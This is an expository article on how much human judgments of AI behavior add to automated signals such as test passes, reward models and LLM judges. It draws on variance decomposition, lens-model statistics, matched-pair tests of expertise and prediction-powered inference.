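# What Human Judgments of AI Behavior Add to Automated Outcome Signals

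## The question and how a judgment can be divided

Developers can evaluate an AI system's behavior with an *automated outcome signal*, a score that requires nobody's opinion, such as the number of tests a program passes, the points at the end of a game, or whether a final answer matches the answer key. They can also ask people to judge the behavior, which is slower and costs far more. Researchers study how much of people's judgments can be predicted from the automated scores, and what the rest consists of. The rest may be carelessness, personal taste, a bias that most people share, or information about what people value that no test had captured.

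METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a case in which the two kinds of score differed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt a task from stdlib-js, a large open-source code library. The agent had to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text while counting characters as a reader sees them, so that an emoji made of several codes counts once. Its code passed all 26 tests that a developer of the library had written for the function, which the agent never saw. METR's staff then read the whole submission and judged that it could not be added to the library as it was. The agent had written too few tests of its own, the documentation was inadequate, the formatting was off, and the code did its own count instead of using the library's existing function for it. The staff estimated that a person would need 15 minutes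 to fix these problems. The staff did not maintain the library themselves, but METR (2026) later asked maintainers of other projects to review AI-written changes and found that these maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

The training of language models has the same two sides. A *preference pair* is two outputs for one prompt, with a label for the one a rater chose. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of conversations between 1,500 people and various language models. One person asked about the president of South Africa. One model answered "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions change and advised the user to check. The person preferred the longer answer. An answer key could have identified the right name, but nobody can tell from the label alone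 whether the person chose that answer for the name, the caution or the length.

A *reward model* learns from many such choices to predict which output people will prefer. In the usual version, the Bradley–Terry model, every output has a hidden score, and the chance that a rater picks output A over output B depends only on the difference between their scores, a and b. That chance is 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b)), so A has a 50% chance of being picked when the scores are equal, 73% when its score is one point higher, and 88% when it is two points higher. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the language model's starting behavior.

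Two cheaper arrangements replace the human rater. An *automated judge* is a language model that a developer prompts to grade or compare outputs. A *verifiable reward* is a training reward that a program computes, for instance by running a test suite or checking an answer. Liu and colleagues point out that verifiable rewards capture a narrow notion of quality that leaves out tone, safety and general helpfulness. These rewards can also misjudge correctness. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a checker that rejects "180 minutes" because the answer key has "3 hours". A person who disagrees with a checker may therefore have noticed the checker's mistake.

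Clicks are a borderline case. People produce them, but nobody has asked those people for a verdict, so they belong with the automated signals.

### Two meanings of "predictable"

Outcomes that a developer records automatically can sometimes predict a human judgment. If a reviewer rejected exactly the code changes that failed their tests, the reviewer would be redundant, at least for that kind of work.

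A human judgment can also be predictable from earlier human judgments. Reward models rely on this. When a reward model correctly predicts choices that were not in its training data, it shows that the raters' choices follow a pattern that a model can learn. It does not show that people added no information, because the model learned the pattern from people's earlier choices.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer coding benchmark that illustrates the difference. More than 20 maintainers of open-source projects each spent over 40 hours per task, much of it writing down the criteria a change must meet before they would accept it. Programs and language models then apply those criteria to new submissions. In one task, the agent has to send every warning through a new function called LOG_WARNING. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long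 warning but wrote the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The screen output is the same either way, but the submission fails a criterion that the maintainer regards as grounds for refusal. If someone later changed where LOG_WARNING sends its text, the lines of the message would end up in different places. A machine can now check any number of submissions for this fault without consulting anyone, but a maintainer first had to identify it as a fault.

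Old judgments may become less useful as the language model changes. Liu and colleagues warn that training against a reward model leads to kinds of outputs that the original raters labeled rarely or never. The language model may then drift toward repetitive or wordy text that scores well but that people dislike. A reward model's accuracy on held-out labels is therefore weak evidence that a developer can stop collecting human judgments.

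### Four parts of a rating

Suppose that many people rate the same set of outputs, and that an analyst subtracts from each person's ratings that person's own average. This centering removes general generosity or severity, which is hard to interpret anyway: as *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces* notes, a high average may reflect real liking or just a habit of using the top of the scale. What is left of each rating is a sum:

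**rating = part predicted by the automated signal + shared residual + personal component + occasion noise**

The predicted part is the best guess at the rating from the signal alone. The rest is the *residual*, which has three components. The *shared residual* is the part people agree on. The *personal component* is a stable difference between one person's judgments and other people's, such as a dislike of terse code. *Occasion noise* is the variation when the same person judges the same item again, perhaps when more tired. This kind of split comes from generalizability theory, a method in educational measurement that divides the variance of scores among raters, tasks and occasions. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) applies it to automated judges.

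If the four parts are uncorrelated, their variances add up. Take invented values that sum to 100:

| Part of the rating | Variance | Returns when the same person rates again | Common to other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the automated signal | 40 | yes | yes |
| Shared residual | 15 | yes | yes |
| Personal component | 25 | yes | no |
| Occasion noise | 20 | no | no |

Four correlations follow.

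- One person's two ratings of the same items have everything in common except the noise: (40 + 15 + 25) / 100 = 0.80.
- Two different people have in common the predicted part and the shared residual: (40 + 15) / 100 = 0.55.
- The signal and one person have 40 units in common. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives 40 / (√40 × √100) = 0.63.
- Averaging over a large panel cancels personal tastes and noise and leaves 55 units of variance. The signal's correlation with that average is 40 / (√40 × √55) = 0.85.

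So the signal predicts a person's ratings better than another person's ratings do, with a correlation of 0.63 against 0.55, but it leaves out 15 units that everyone shares, more than a quarter of what the panel agrees on. A developer who used agreement between people as the standard (the *human agreement ceiling*) would wrongly conclude that the signal had replaced the rater. The second person's ratings predict less well only because they also contain that person's own tastes and noise. The average of a large panel contains neither, and it correlates with a single person's ratings at 0.74. A better test is to subtract the predicted part from each person's ratings before comparing people. The remainders of two raters correlate at 15 / 60, or 0.25, and would correlate at zero if the signal had captured everything that people share.

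The same reversal occurs in real data. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts who annotated records of AI agents' work agreed with one another on 92.6% of items and with an automated pipeline on 95.7%. These percentages don't show whether the experts tended to disagree with the pipeline on the same items.

Studies of taste have made much of this split with real ratings. In *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation* (Leder, Goller and colleagues, 2016), 95 women rated 100 male faces and 100 abstract artworks, then rated them all again a week later. For the women told to follow their own taste, about 50% of the variance in the face ratings was shared, 29% was personal and 21% was error, after differences in general generosity were removed. These figures are close to the 55, 25 and 20 in the invented example. The study had no automated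 signal, so its shared figure corresponds to the top two rows of the table combined. For the artworks, about 19% was shared and 55% was personal.

These proportions depend on the response format, the items and the trait being judged. *Determinants of Shared and Idiosyncratic Contributions to Judgments of Faces* reports that yes-or-no answers produced more shared variance than answers on a multi-point scale, and that a more varied set of faces also increased shared variance. Judgments of directly visible traits, such as masculinity, were mostly shared, while judgments of trustworthiness were mostly personal. A developer who changes the response format may therefore see agreement rise even though the raters' opinions have not changed.

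Whether the personal component counts as noise depends on what the ratings are for. Olivier Sibony, a co-author of the book *Noise*, told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating reflects the employee's performance, and he counted the evaluator's idiosyncratic reactions as part of the noise. That is reasonable when a company sets pay, but for an assistant that serves one user, the personal component is a large part of what the developer wants to know. Standard reward modeling also treats this component as noise by default. As Liu and colleagues explain, the basic Bradley–Terry model assumes that all raters share one underlying preference, so it can only represent stable differences between them as randomness in the choice.

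### Shared bias and value information

The 15 shared units may be the part worth paying people for, but a shared residual can be either *shared bias*, which people would disown on reflection or with better information, or *value information*, which they would still endorse on reflection and which a developer can use to decide what to aim for.

Raters may share several well-known biases. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that longer answers tend to look more helpful and that fluent wrong answers tend to win raters over. Wang and colleagues add a preference for answers that match what the user already believes. If nearly every rater favors longer answers, averaging the ratings doesn't remove the bias, and a larger panel only measures it more precisely. In the worked example, the 15 units could reflect an objection to undocumented code or a preference for long answers.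 All four correlations would be the same in either case, so agreement among raters cannot show which explanation is right.

On some items the distinction may not apply. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, concede that there may be no true reward function when the standard is subjective, as with aesthetic criteria. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) goes further, arguing that labels range from stable preferences to answers people give without having any preference. When a rater has no preference, it makes little sense to ask whether they would stand by their answer.

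### What to measure

To measure occasion noise, the same person judges the same item again after a delay, and any change counts as noise. With one rating per person, the personal component can't be separated from the noise, so only their total is known (45 units in the example). Self-consistency also limits how far people can be expected to agree with each other. In *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces*, raters who judged the gender of unfamiliar faces correlated at 0.87 with their own earlier answers and at 0.79 with other people, a small gap that leaves little room for personal views. For dominance the figures were 0.62 and 0.37. People may remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make them look more consistent than they are. *The intrinsic variance of beauty judgment* found that memory contributed little to the consistency of beauty ratings, but a reviewer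 may well remember rejecting a particular piece of code.

Using several raters per item separates the shared residual from the personal component. Repeated ratings from one rater cannot do this, because a personal quirk recurs as reliably as a view that everyone holds. The same problem arises when someone checks an automated judge by studying its scores alone. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) shows that errors a single judge repeats merge with the differences between the items. Nobody can recover the four parts from a typical preference record, which *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes as a prompt, two responses and a label, without a dependable way to identify the rater.

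To tell shared bias from value information, a researcher needs judgments that people make after reflection or after the consequences are known. For example, a rater who preferred a fluent answer can choose again after seeing a fact-check. The maintainer's objection to the mixed LOG_WARNING lines is in effect a prediction that later events can test. When somebody changes the function, the rest of the message will either go to the wrong place or not. No such event can test an objection to an answer's tone, so the researcher can only ask the same people again once they have had time to think or have learned something new.

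## Testing whether a judgment holds information a measurement lacks

The part of a judgment that an automated signal doesn't predict, called the residual, could be pure noise. Long before anyone rated language models, psychologists worked on how to test this, with clinicians and other professionals as the judges and a formula as the automated signal.

Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* reviewed studies in which people and formulas predicted the same results from the same kind of data. One example in *The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* is predicting faculty ratings of new PhDs from their test scores, grades and letters of recommendation. Formulas with statistically fitted weights did better than trained intuition. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) describes Grove and colleagues' later review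 of 136 studies, in which the formula was typically at least as accurate as the person. Only eight studies clearly favored the clinician, and in those the clinician tended to have more data than the formula.

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) works out when a formula fitted to a judge's past judgments, rather than to outcomes, predicts better than the judge. The formula can predict better because it applies the judge's rule more consistently than the judge does. Psychologists call replacing the judge with such a formula *bootstrapping*. A reward model is also fitted to human judgments, so it too may outperform the individual raters who trained it.

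All of these comparisons measure who is more accurate. A judge can lose and still know something that the formula lacks.

### The lens model equation

The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, treats the judgment and the outcome as two separate functions of the same pieces of information, called cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) uses a study by Einhorn as its example. Three pathologists rated the severity of Hodgkin's disease from 193 biopsy slides. The cues were nine characteristics of the slides, and the outcome was how many months each patient lived. The correlation between ratings and survival was almost exactly zero.

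A researcher fits two linear regressions on the cues, one predicting the outcome and one predicting the judgments. The correlation between judgment and outcome then splits into two terms:

**r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)**

- r is the judge's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcome.
- Re is the correlation between the outcome and the best linear prediction of it from the cues. It measures how predictable the outcome is.
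- Rs is the correlation between the judgments and the best linear prediction of them from the cues. It measures how consistently the judge follows a linear rule.
- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues roughly as the outcome does.
- C is the correlation between the two sets of errors, or residuals.

C is the term that bears on hidden information. Suppose some patients live longer than their slides would suggest. C is positive if the pathologist also tends to rate those patients as healthier than the pathologist's usual rule implies, and zero if the departures from the rule are only carelessness.

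If G = 0.9, Re = 0.8 and Rs = 0.7, the first term is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.50, which is the judge's accuracy when C is zero. The two square roots are 0.60 and 0.71, so when C = 0.3 the second term is 0.3 × 0.60 × 0.71 = 0.13 and accuracy rises to 0.63.

The bootstrapped copy of this judge has an accuracy of G × Re, or 0.72, so it is more accurate than the judge in both cases. C would have to reach about 0.50 for the judge to match it. But when C is 0.3, replacing the judge with the copy loses information. A formula fitted to the outcome has an accuracy of 0.80, and adding the judge's residual as another predictor raises that to √(0.64 + 0.3² × 0.36) = 0.82. This gain of 0.02 is much smaller than the rise in the judge's own accuracy from 0.50 to 0.63.

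Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, collected these statistics for 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers, covering almost 320,000 judgments. (The published 2008 version covers 249 tasks.) Average accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.64 for the bootstrapped copies. C averaged only 0.05. Kaufmann and colleagues cite an average of 0.08 from an earlier review, and left C out of their own analysis because it was so small.

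That average is weak evidence that judges rarely know more than the formula. Karelaia and Hogarth entered zero for the many papers that reported no value for C. They considered this reasonable given how the experimenters had generated the data, and judges in a laboratory task may have no other information when the experimenter supplies every cue. C averaged 0.03 in tasks that gave judges the cues and 0.13 in tasks where judges had to find or assess the cues themselves. It averaged 0.03 for novices and 0.17 for experts. Experts were no more accurate overall than novices, though their tasks were somewhat less predictable.

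Karelaia and Hogarth point out that a positive C has two possible causes. The judge may have used information that the researcher didn't record, or may have combined the recorded cues in a nonlinear way. The difference matters to someone deciding whether to keep paying a judge, because a more flexible algorithm could learn a nonlinear rule from the same data but could not recover unrecorded information.

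### Swapping judgments between matched cases

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that doesn't depend on a linear model or any other particular algorithm. Its null hypothesis is that, among cases with the same recorded features, the expert's prediction is statistically independent of the outcome. If that is true, an algorithm with those features could in principle supply everything the expert adds. The test has four steps.

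1. Pair up cases whose recorded features are identical, or as close as possible.
2. Within each pair, toss a coin and swap the expert's two predictions if it lands heads. The features and outcomes stay where they are.
3. Repeat this many times to produce, say, 1,000 shuffled datasets.
4. Count how often the shuffled predictions fit the outcomes at least as well as the real ones did, breaking ties at random. That share is, in effect, the p-value.

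Under the null hypothesis, the expert's predictions hold no information beyond the measured features, so swapping the predictions for two cases with identical-looking features should improve accuracy about as often as it reduces it. If swapping almost always reduces accuracy, the expert could distinguish the cases using information the features lack.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals' emergency departments with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. The algorithm was the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard measure of risk that doctors compute from nine characteristics such as pulse, blood pressure and hemoglobin. The researchers treated the decision to hospitalize as a prediction that the patient would need urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, die within 30 days, or return within 30 days after being sent home. About 42% of patients had one of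 these outcomes.

| Decision rule | Patients hospitalized | Decisions that proved correct | Patients with a bad outcome whom the rule hospitalized | Other patients whom the rule sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The score looks better than the human decisions on accuracy alone, but the swapping test checks whether those decisions hold information that the patients' features lack. Among 100 pairs of patients with identical features, swapping the decisions changed the number of errors in only six pairs, because in the rest the two decisions or the two outcomes were the same. Five of those swaps made the decisions worse and one made them better. Six fair coin flips would split at least this unevenly in the same direction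 about 4 times in 64, counting ties with the observed result as half, which is close to the reported p-value of 0.061. With 1,000 such pairs, 42 swaps made the decisions worse and 2 made them better, and the p-value fell below 0.001.

So the physicians had information that the nine features lack. It may have included whether the patient takes blood thinners, which worsen bleeding and which the score leaves out. The result holds only for the features that were recorded, so if a hospital added blood thinners to its form, the test would have to be repeated with ten features.

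Part of the 42-to-2 margin may also come from how the hospitals observed outcomes. A patient in the hospital who needs urgent treatment can be counted when they receive it, whereas a patient at home who needed it is counted only after returning or dying. Alur and colleagues argue that the problem is limited here because a separate specialist usually decides on the treatment and the data include readmissions. They acknowledge that their method doesn't account for decisions that affect the outcome.

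A person can be less accurate than an algorithm and still add information the algorithm lacks. Alur and colleagues give a stylized case in which the outcome is the sum of a recorded quantity X and an unrecorded quantity U, plus noise. The algorithm predicts X. The expert notices only whether each quantity is positive or negative, and answers with the sum of the two signs (+1 or −1 each). If two cases both have X = 8, but U is 1 in one and −1 in the other, their outcomes are 9 and 7, ignoring noise. The algorithm predicts 8 both times and misses by 1. The expert answers 2 and 0 and misses by 7 both times. But only the expert's answers show which outcome is higher, and someone who combined them with the algorithm's predictions could get both outcomes exactly right.

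For AI systems, the recorded feature could be a perfect test result and the prediction a reviewer's verdict. A researcher would pair code changes that passed all their tests, one accepted by the reviewer and one rejected, and see which later caused problems. But a rejected change usually never goes into use, so nobody learns what it would have done. Matching also becomes hard with many features, and Alur and colleagues say their procedure doesn't scale well to such data.

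### Finding the cases where judgment helps

Almost no two X-rays are identical, so exact pairs are rarely available. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) instead groups cases that are *indistinguishable* to a chosen class of algorithms, meaning that within each group, no algorithm in the class has predictions with more than a slight relationship to the outcome. It then fits a simple regression of the outcome on the human judgment within each group. If the judgment and the outcome vary together in a group, the regression's mean squared error there is lower than that of every algorithm in the class, by at least four times the squared covariance of judgment and outcome, less a small allowance for imperfect grouping. If they don't vary together, the regression gives the judgment no weight.

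The researchers tried this on 500 chest X-rays, using eight leading algorithms for detecting a collapsed lung. Over all the images, three radiologists and the algorithms performed about equally well. All eight algorithms labeled 148 of the images as showing the condition, so they wrongly flagged every healthy patient in that group. The three radiologists correctly cleared 43%, 48% and 19% of those healthy patients, while correctly identifying 84%, 73% and 93% of the sick ones. The radiologists had the same images as the algorithms and no other facts about the patients, so they were using information in the images that these eight algorithms missed, though another algorithm might detect it.

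A second experiment used a much larger class of algorithms. People looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had got out. The algorithms were an infinite family of small decision trees that used 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The researchers built a predictor to match the whole family. It was right 72.2% of the time, while the best group of human guessers was right 67.3% of the time. But among photographs with similar predictor scores, the human guesses still correlated with the true result.

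### When the judge also acts

Much expert judgment consists of acting on a case, unlike a physician's diagnosis, which doesn't change what is on an X-ray. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisors at Georgia State University who worked with an algorithm that flags students at risk. After each meeting, the advisors logged which of 20 interventions they had made, such as correcting a student's schedule. One advisor learned that a student had a condition that made walking difficult and picked classes in nearby buildings.

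Schechtman and colleagues call an action *expertly targeted* if it meets three conditions: it improves the student's outcome, the advisor chose it because of information the algorithm lacks, and it works better because of the circumstance that prompted it. They adapted the swapping test by pairing students with similar records and exchanging the advisors' actions instead of predictions. The data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings. Five of the 20 types of intervention had a statistically significant relationship with grades or enrollment in the next term. Those five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 interventions in the logs, so they estimate that 67% of the interventions were potentially expertly targeted.

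"Potentially" is an important qualification in that estimate. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records of features, actions and outcomes are not enough to establish expert targeting, because an action that changes an outcome can produce the same statistical pattern as a hidden cause that affects both. Three of the five interventions were associated with worse grades, either because the advice did harm or because advisors gave it to students who were already in trouble. The advisors' written notes support the second explanation, since advisors most often said they told a student to make an appointment because the student had stopped engaging. The notes also provide a more trivial explanation for the link between schedule recommendations and enrollment, which is that students who plan to return are the ones who ask for a schedule.

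The 67% also counts every use of an intervention once that type has passed the test. The researchers matched students on the current semester and on information from the time they enrolled, so an advisor who reacted only to last term's grades, which are also in the university's computers, could have produced a significant result.

A code reviewer faces the same problem as the advisor. If the reviewer's objection leads the programmer to fix a fault, the change later works well, and the objection seems mistaken from the record.

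### When no outcome exists

Every test so far compares the judgment with an outcome, such as a death, a readmission, a grade or an escape. A complaint about an answer's tone has no such outcome to compare it with. A researcher might instead hope to infer what a person wants from their behavior, by separating their wants from the mistakes they make in pursuing them.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behavior alone cannot separate a person's preferences from their skill and bias. They describe a person by a *reward function*, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a *planner*, which turns that reward into behavior and contains all of the person's skill and bias. An observer sees only the behavior. For any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior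 from that reward function. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the observer can predict everything the person will do.

A rater who reliably picks the longer of two answers may value detail and choose well, may value accuracy and mistake length for a sign of it, or may want bad answers and be very bad at identifying them. All three explanations fit every recorded choice, but the assistant that would suit the rater is different in each case.

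Preferring the simplest account of a person's behavior does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the planner and the reward, and they show that some absurd accounts are about as short as any can be. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves that way. In another, the person is perfectly rational and values doing exactly what they do. A third account, about as simple as the sensible one, reverses the signs of both the sensible planner and its reward, so the person wants the opposite of what we suppose and always fails to get it. The sensible account is probably longer than the first two, because it must also specify the strength of each bias in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann give arguments for this conjecture but no proof.

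One reply is that program length depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed to make the sensible account the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann concede this and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, a term with no agreed definition.

Another reply is to assume, as in the Bradley–Terry model, that people are roughly rational and err at random. This works when the errors are random, but the model counts a systematic error, such as mistaking length for accuracy, as a preference. Some theorists instead treat biases as sensible ways to reduce mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this approach is extremely hard to carry out and presumes that people want what evolution "wanted".

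The strongest reply is that people infer one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that people didn't learn these from observation alone. They hope that a few such assumptions plus enough data would be enough to make these inferences, and point to an early attempt in which a learned planner starts out close to rational and then adapts to a systematically irrational agent. On this view, a developer can learn what people value from their judgments only by adding an assumption that the judgments don't contain.

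### Substitutes for the missing outcome

Researchers check value judgments by comparing them with later outcomes, reflective judgments or a second panel's judgments. Each comparison relies on an assumption of this kind.

A later outcome is the most objective of these, but someone has to decide that it represents what mattered. The emergency-room study counted needless hospitalization as an error because medical guidelines discourage it, but a frightened patient might disagree. Using a later outcome also assumes that it would have been observed whatever the judge decided, which isn't true for code that a reviewer rejected.

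Using a person's reflective judgment as the standard assumes that reflection removes errors without adding new ones. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people gave conflicting answers about the rational choice in a puzzle about gambles. When the experimenters argued for one of the answers, some participants changed their minds. This doesn't show whether the argument corrected them or merely persuaded them. People's accounts of their own values can even change with the order of the questions.

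A second panel is often the easiest substitute to arrange. The "true" diagnoses in the X-ray study were the majority votes of five other radiologists, so any habit that radiologists share counted as accuracy. Older lens model studies also used human opinion as the standard. In one that Kaufmann and colleagues list, 13 physicians judged the severity of heart failure, and the standard was a single physician's opinion. Kaufmann and Wittmann found that replacing judges with their bootstrapped copies helped more when the standard was objective than when it was another person's opinion or a test score, possibly because two people share reactions that the cues don't capture and a copy built from the cues loses them.

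The reactions that both panels share may reflect knowledge or prejudice, and C and the swapping test can't distinguish the two. A researcher who suspects a preference for long answers can trim the answers to equal length before showing them to the second panel. This removes that bias but not any others the panels share.

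## How many human labels an automated judge can replace

A developer can estimate what share of an assistant's answers people would accept without having people label every answer. An automated judge can score all the answers, and people can label a small random sample to measure the judge's error. The number of human labels this saves depends on how well the judge predicts them, and it is often smaller than a high agreement rate would suggest.

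The standard method is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced under that name in 2023. It starts with the average automated score and corrects it using outputs that also have human scores, by adding the average of the human score minus the automated score. Suppose a judge accepts 78% of 10,000 answers. On a random sample of 200 other answers, the judge accepts 80% and people accept 74%. The judge's acceptance rate is 6 points too high on the sample, so the estimate is 78 − 6 = 72%. This estimate is right on average however inaccurate the judge is, as long as the sample is random.

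A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the variance:

**variance = Var(A) / N + Var(H − A) / n**

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) averages the automated score A over N outputs that have no human score, then corrects that average by adding the mean of H − A over n outputs that also have a human score H. As N grows, the uncertainty in the first average shrinks toward zero, leaving only the uncertainty in the correction. If H − A varies more than H does, plain PPI is less precise than using the n human scores alone.

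The remedy is to multiply the automated scores by a weight λ. With unlimited automated scores, the variance becomes Var(H − λA) / n, which is smallest when λ = Cov(H, A) / Var(A). The minimum is Var(H) × (1 − ρ²) / n, where ρ is the correlation between the automated and human scores. Human labels alone would give Var(H) / n, so adding the judge is equivalent to multiplying the number of human labels by 1 / (1 − ρ²). The number of human labels needed for a given precision is therefore proportional to 1 − ρ², the share of the variance in human labels that the judge doesn't predict.

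If ρ = 0.6, then 1 − ρ² = 0.64, so 640 human labels combined with the automated judge give as precise an estimate as 1,000 human labels alone. Matching that precision takes 910 human labels at ρ = 0.3 and 190 at ρ = 0.9.

Adding more automated scores reduces the number of human reviews a study needs, but only down to a limit. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) considers a study that would need 200 human reviews without a judge. If ρ² is 0.7, the study needs 65 human reviews when the judge scores 2,000 outputs, and at least 60 no matter how many outputs the judge scores.

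### What an agreement rate leaves open

Developers often justify an automated judge by how often it agrees with people. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge with an agreement rate of r can still score a model too high or too low by up to 1 − r. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of answers can overrate one model by 15 points and underrate another by 15, so its ranking is guaranteed to be correct only when the models are more than 30 points apart. Suppose people would accept 60% of model A's answers and 80% of model B's. If all the judge's errors raise A's score and lower B's, A scores 75% and B scores 65%. Leading models often differ by only a few points, so ranking them reliably on agreement alone would take an agreement rate above 99%.

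That is the worst case, but a judge's errors tend to depend on the model it is judging. If a model correctly answers a question that the judge gets wrong, the judge marks the answer wrong. Dorner and colleagues show that this can completely reverse a ranking on two-choice questions if every model correctly answers all the questions the judge gets right and some that it gets wrong. They also used Llama-3-70B's answers as the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Llama answered 79% of the questions correctly, but using its key badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models.

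High agreement between a judge and human labels does not guarantee that fewer human labels are needed. If a model is right 95% of the time and a judge accepts a random 95% of its answers, the judge's verdicts will match the correct labels on about 90.5% of answers, even though they give no information about which answers are wrong.

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated running ordinary significance tests on a judge's scores without the correction. When no real difference exists, these tests should report one only 5% of the time. For ratings on a multi-point scale, the false-positive rate was highest when agreement, on several standard measures, was between 0.80 and 0.90, and it returned to normal only above 0.99. A likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, any systematic bias is easier to mistake for a real effect.

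One of Arawjo's constructed examples compares two versions of an assistant that gives written feedback, one of which is instructed to write plainly. The simulated judge rewards length, and the plain version is shorter. On 60 items, the judge's scores showed no difference between the versions, although its agreement with human labels was 0.83. A PPI correction with 15 human labels per version, which did not require knowing about the length bias, put the plain version ahead by 1.43 points out of 25, close to the true gain of 1.5.

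Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per condition and never fewer than 15. The developer must also tune the judge on separate data, since a judge tuned on the labeled items will look more accurate than it is. In Arawjo's simulations, using a judge with a ρ² of 0.4 was equivalent to having about 1.5 times as many human labels, and a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 was hardly worth using.

### The factor-of-two limit

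Dorner and colleagues' main theorem applies to a judge that is no more accurate than the model it evaluates. On pass-or-fail scores, such a judge has a ρ² of at most 0.5, so no unbiased method that samples outputs at random can save more than half the human labels, however many automated scores it uses.

The reason is that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model it grades. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right and the judge is wrong about 100 of them. In the most favorable case, the judge flags all 100 bad answers and wrongly flags 100 good ones. Half of the flagged answers are then good, and only a person can tell which. Here ρ² is 0.44, so 560 human labels combined with the judge give the same precision as 1,000 without it. In the least favorable case, the judge approves every answer, which also makes it wrong about 100 of them but saves no human labels.

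Dorner and colleagues calculated the most an automated judge could reduce the number of labels needed on two benchmarks. On MMLU, the true score came from the answer key, and the automated score was whether a model's answer matched the judge's own. Adding the judge was equivalent to having less than twice as many labels, often much less, except when leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, experts had chosen the better of two chatbot answers, and GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Adding GPT-4's judgments was equivalent to nearly doubling the expert labels for some of the six models, but never reached a full doubling.

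The factor rose when Dorner and colleagues let the judge express uncertainty, using the probability that Llama-3.1-405B assigned to each MMLU answer, but it stayed below two for Claude 3.5, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5. These models are all old now, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the model it evaluates, so the limit still applies to better judges if the models they evaluate improve as quickly.

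The limit rises when judging is easier than doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the maximum factor is four instead of two. Criteria like those the FrontierCode maintainers wrote may raise the limit this way, since it is much easier to check whether a program sends every line through LOG_WARNING than to write the program.

### Correcting for two kinds of error

PPI corrects only the judge's average error. Another approach measures how often the judge accepts good answers and how often it rejects bad ones. If a judge accepts 90% of good answers and rejects 70% of bad ones, and half of a model's answers are good, it will accept 0.9 × 50% + 0.3 × 50% = 60%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, run this calculation backward with a formula from 1978:

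**true share = (share accepted + rejection rate for bad answers − 1) / (acceptance rate for good answers + rejection rate for bad answers − 1)**

In the example this is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.5.

The method can be worse than using human labels alone. It uses the labels only to learn the judge's two rates, and dividing by a number below one (0.6 here) magnifies any error in those rates. Lee and colleagues work out when the method beats human labels alone, assuming unlimited automated scores. A judge that is equally accurate on good and bad answers must be right more than about 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the method does better only if the true share lies between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tried met the requirements on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous answers, though Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than weaker judges. GPT-4.1-mini did meet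 them on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

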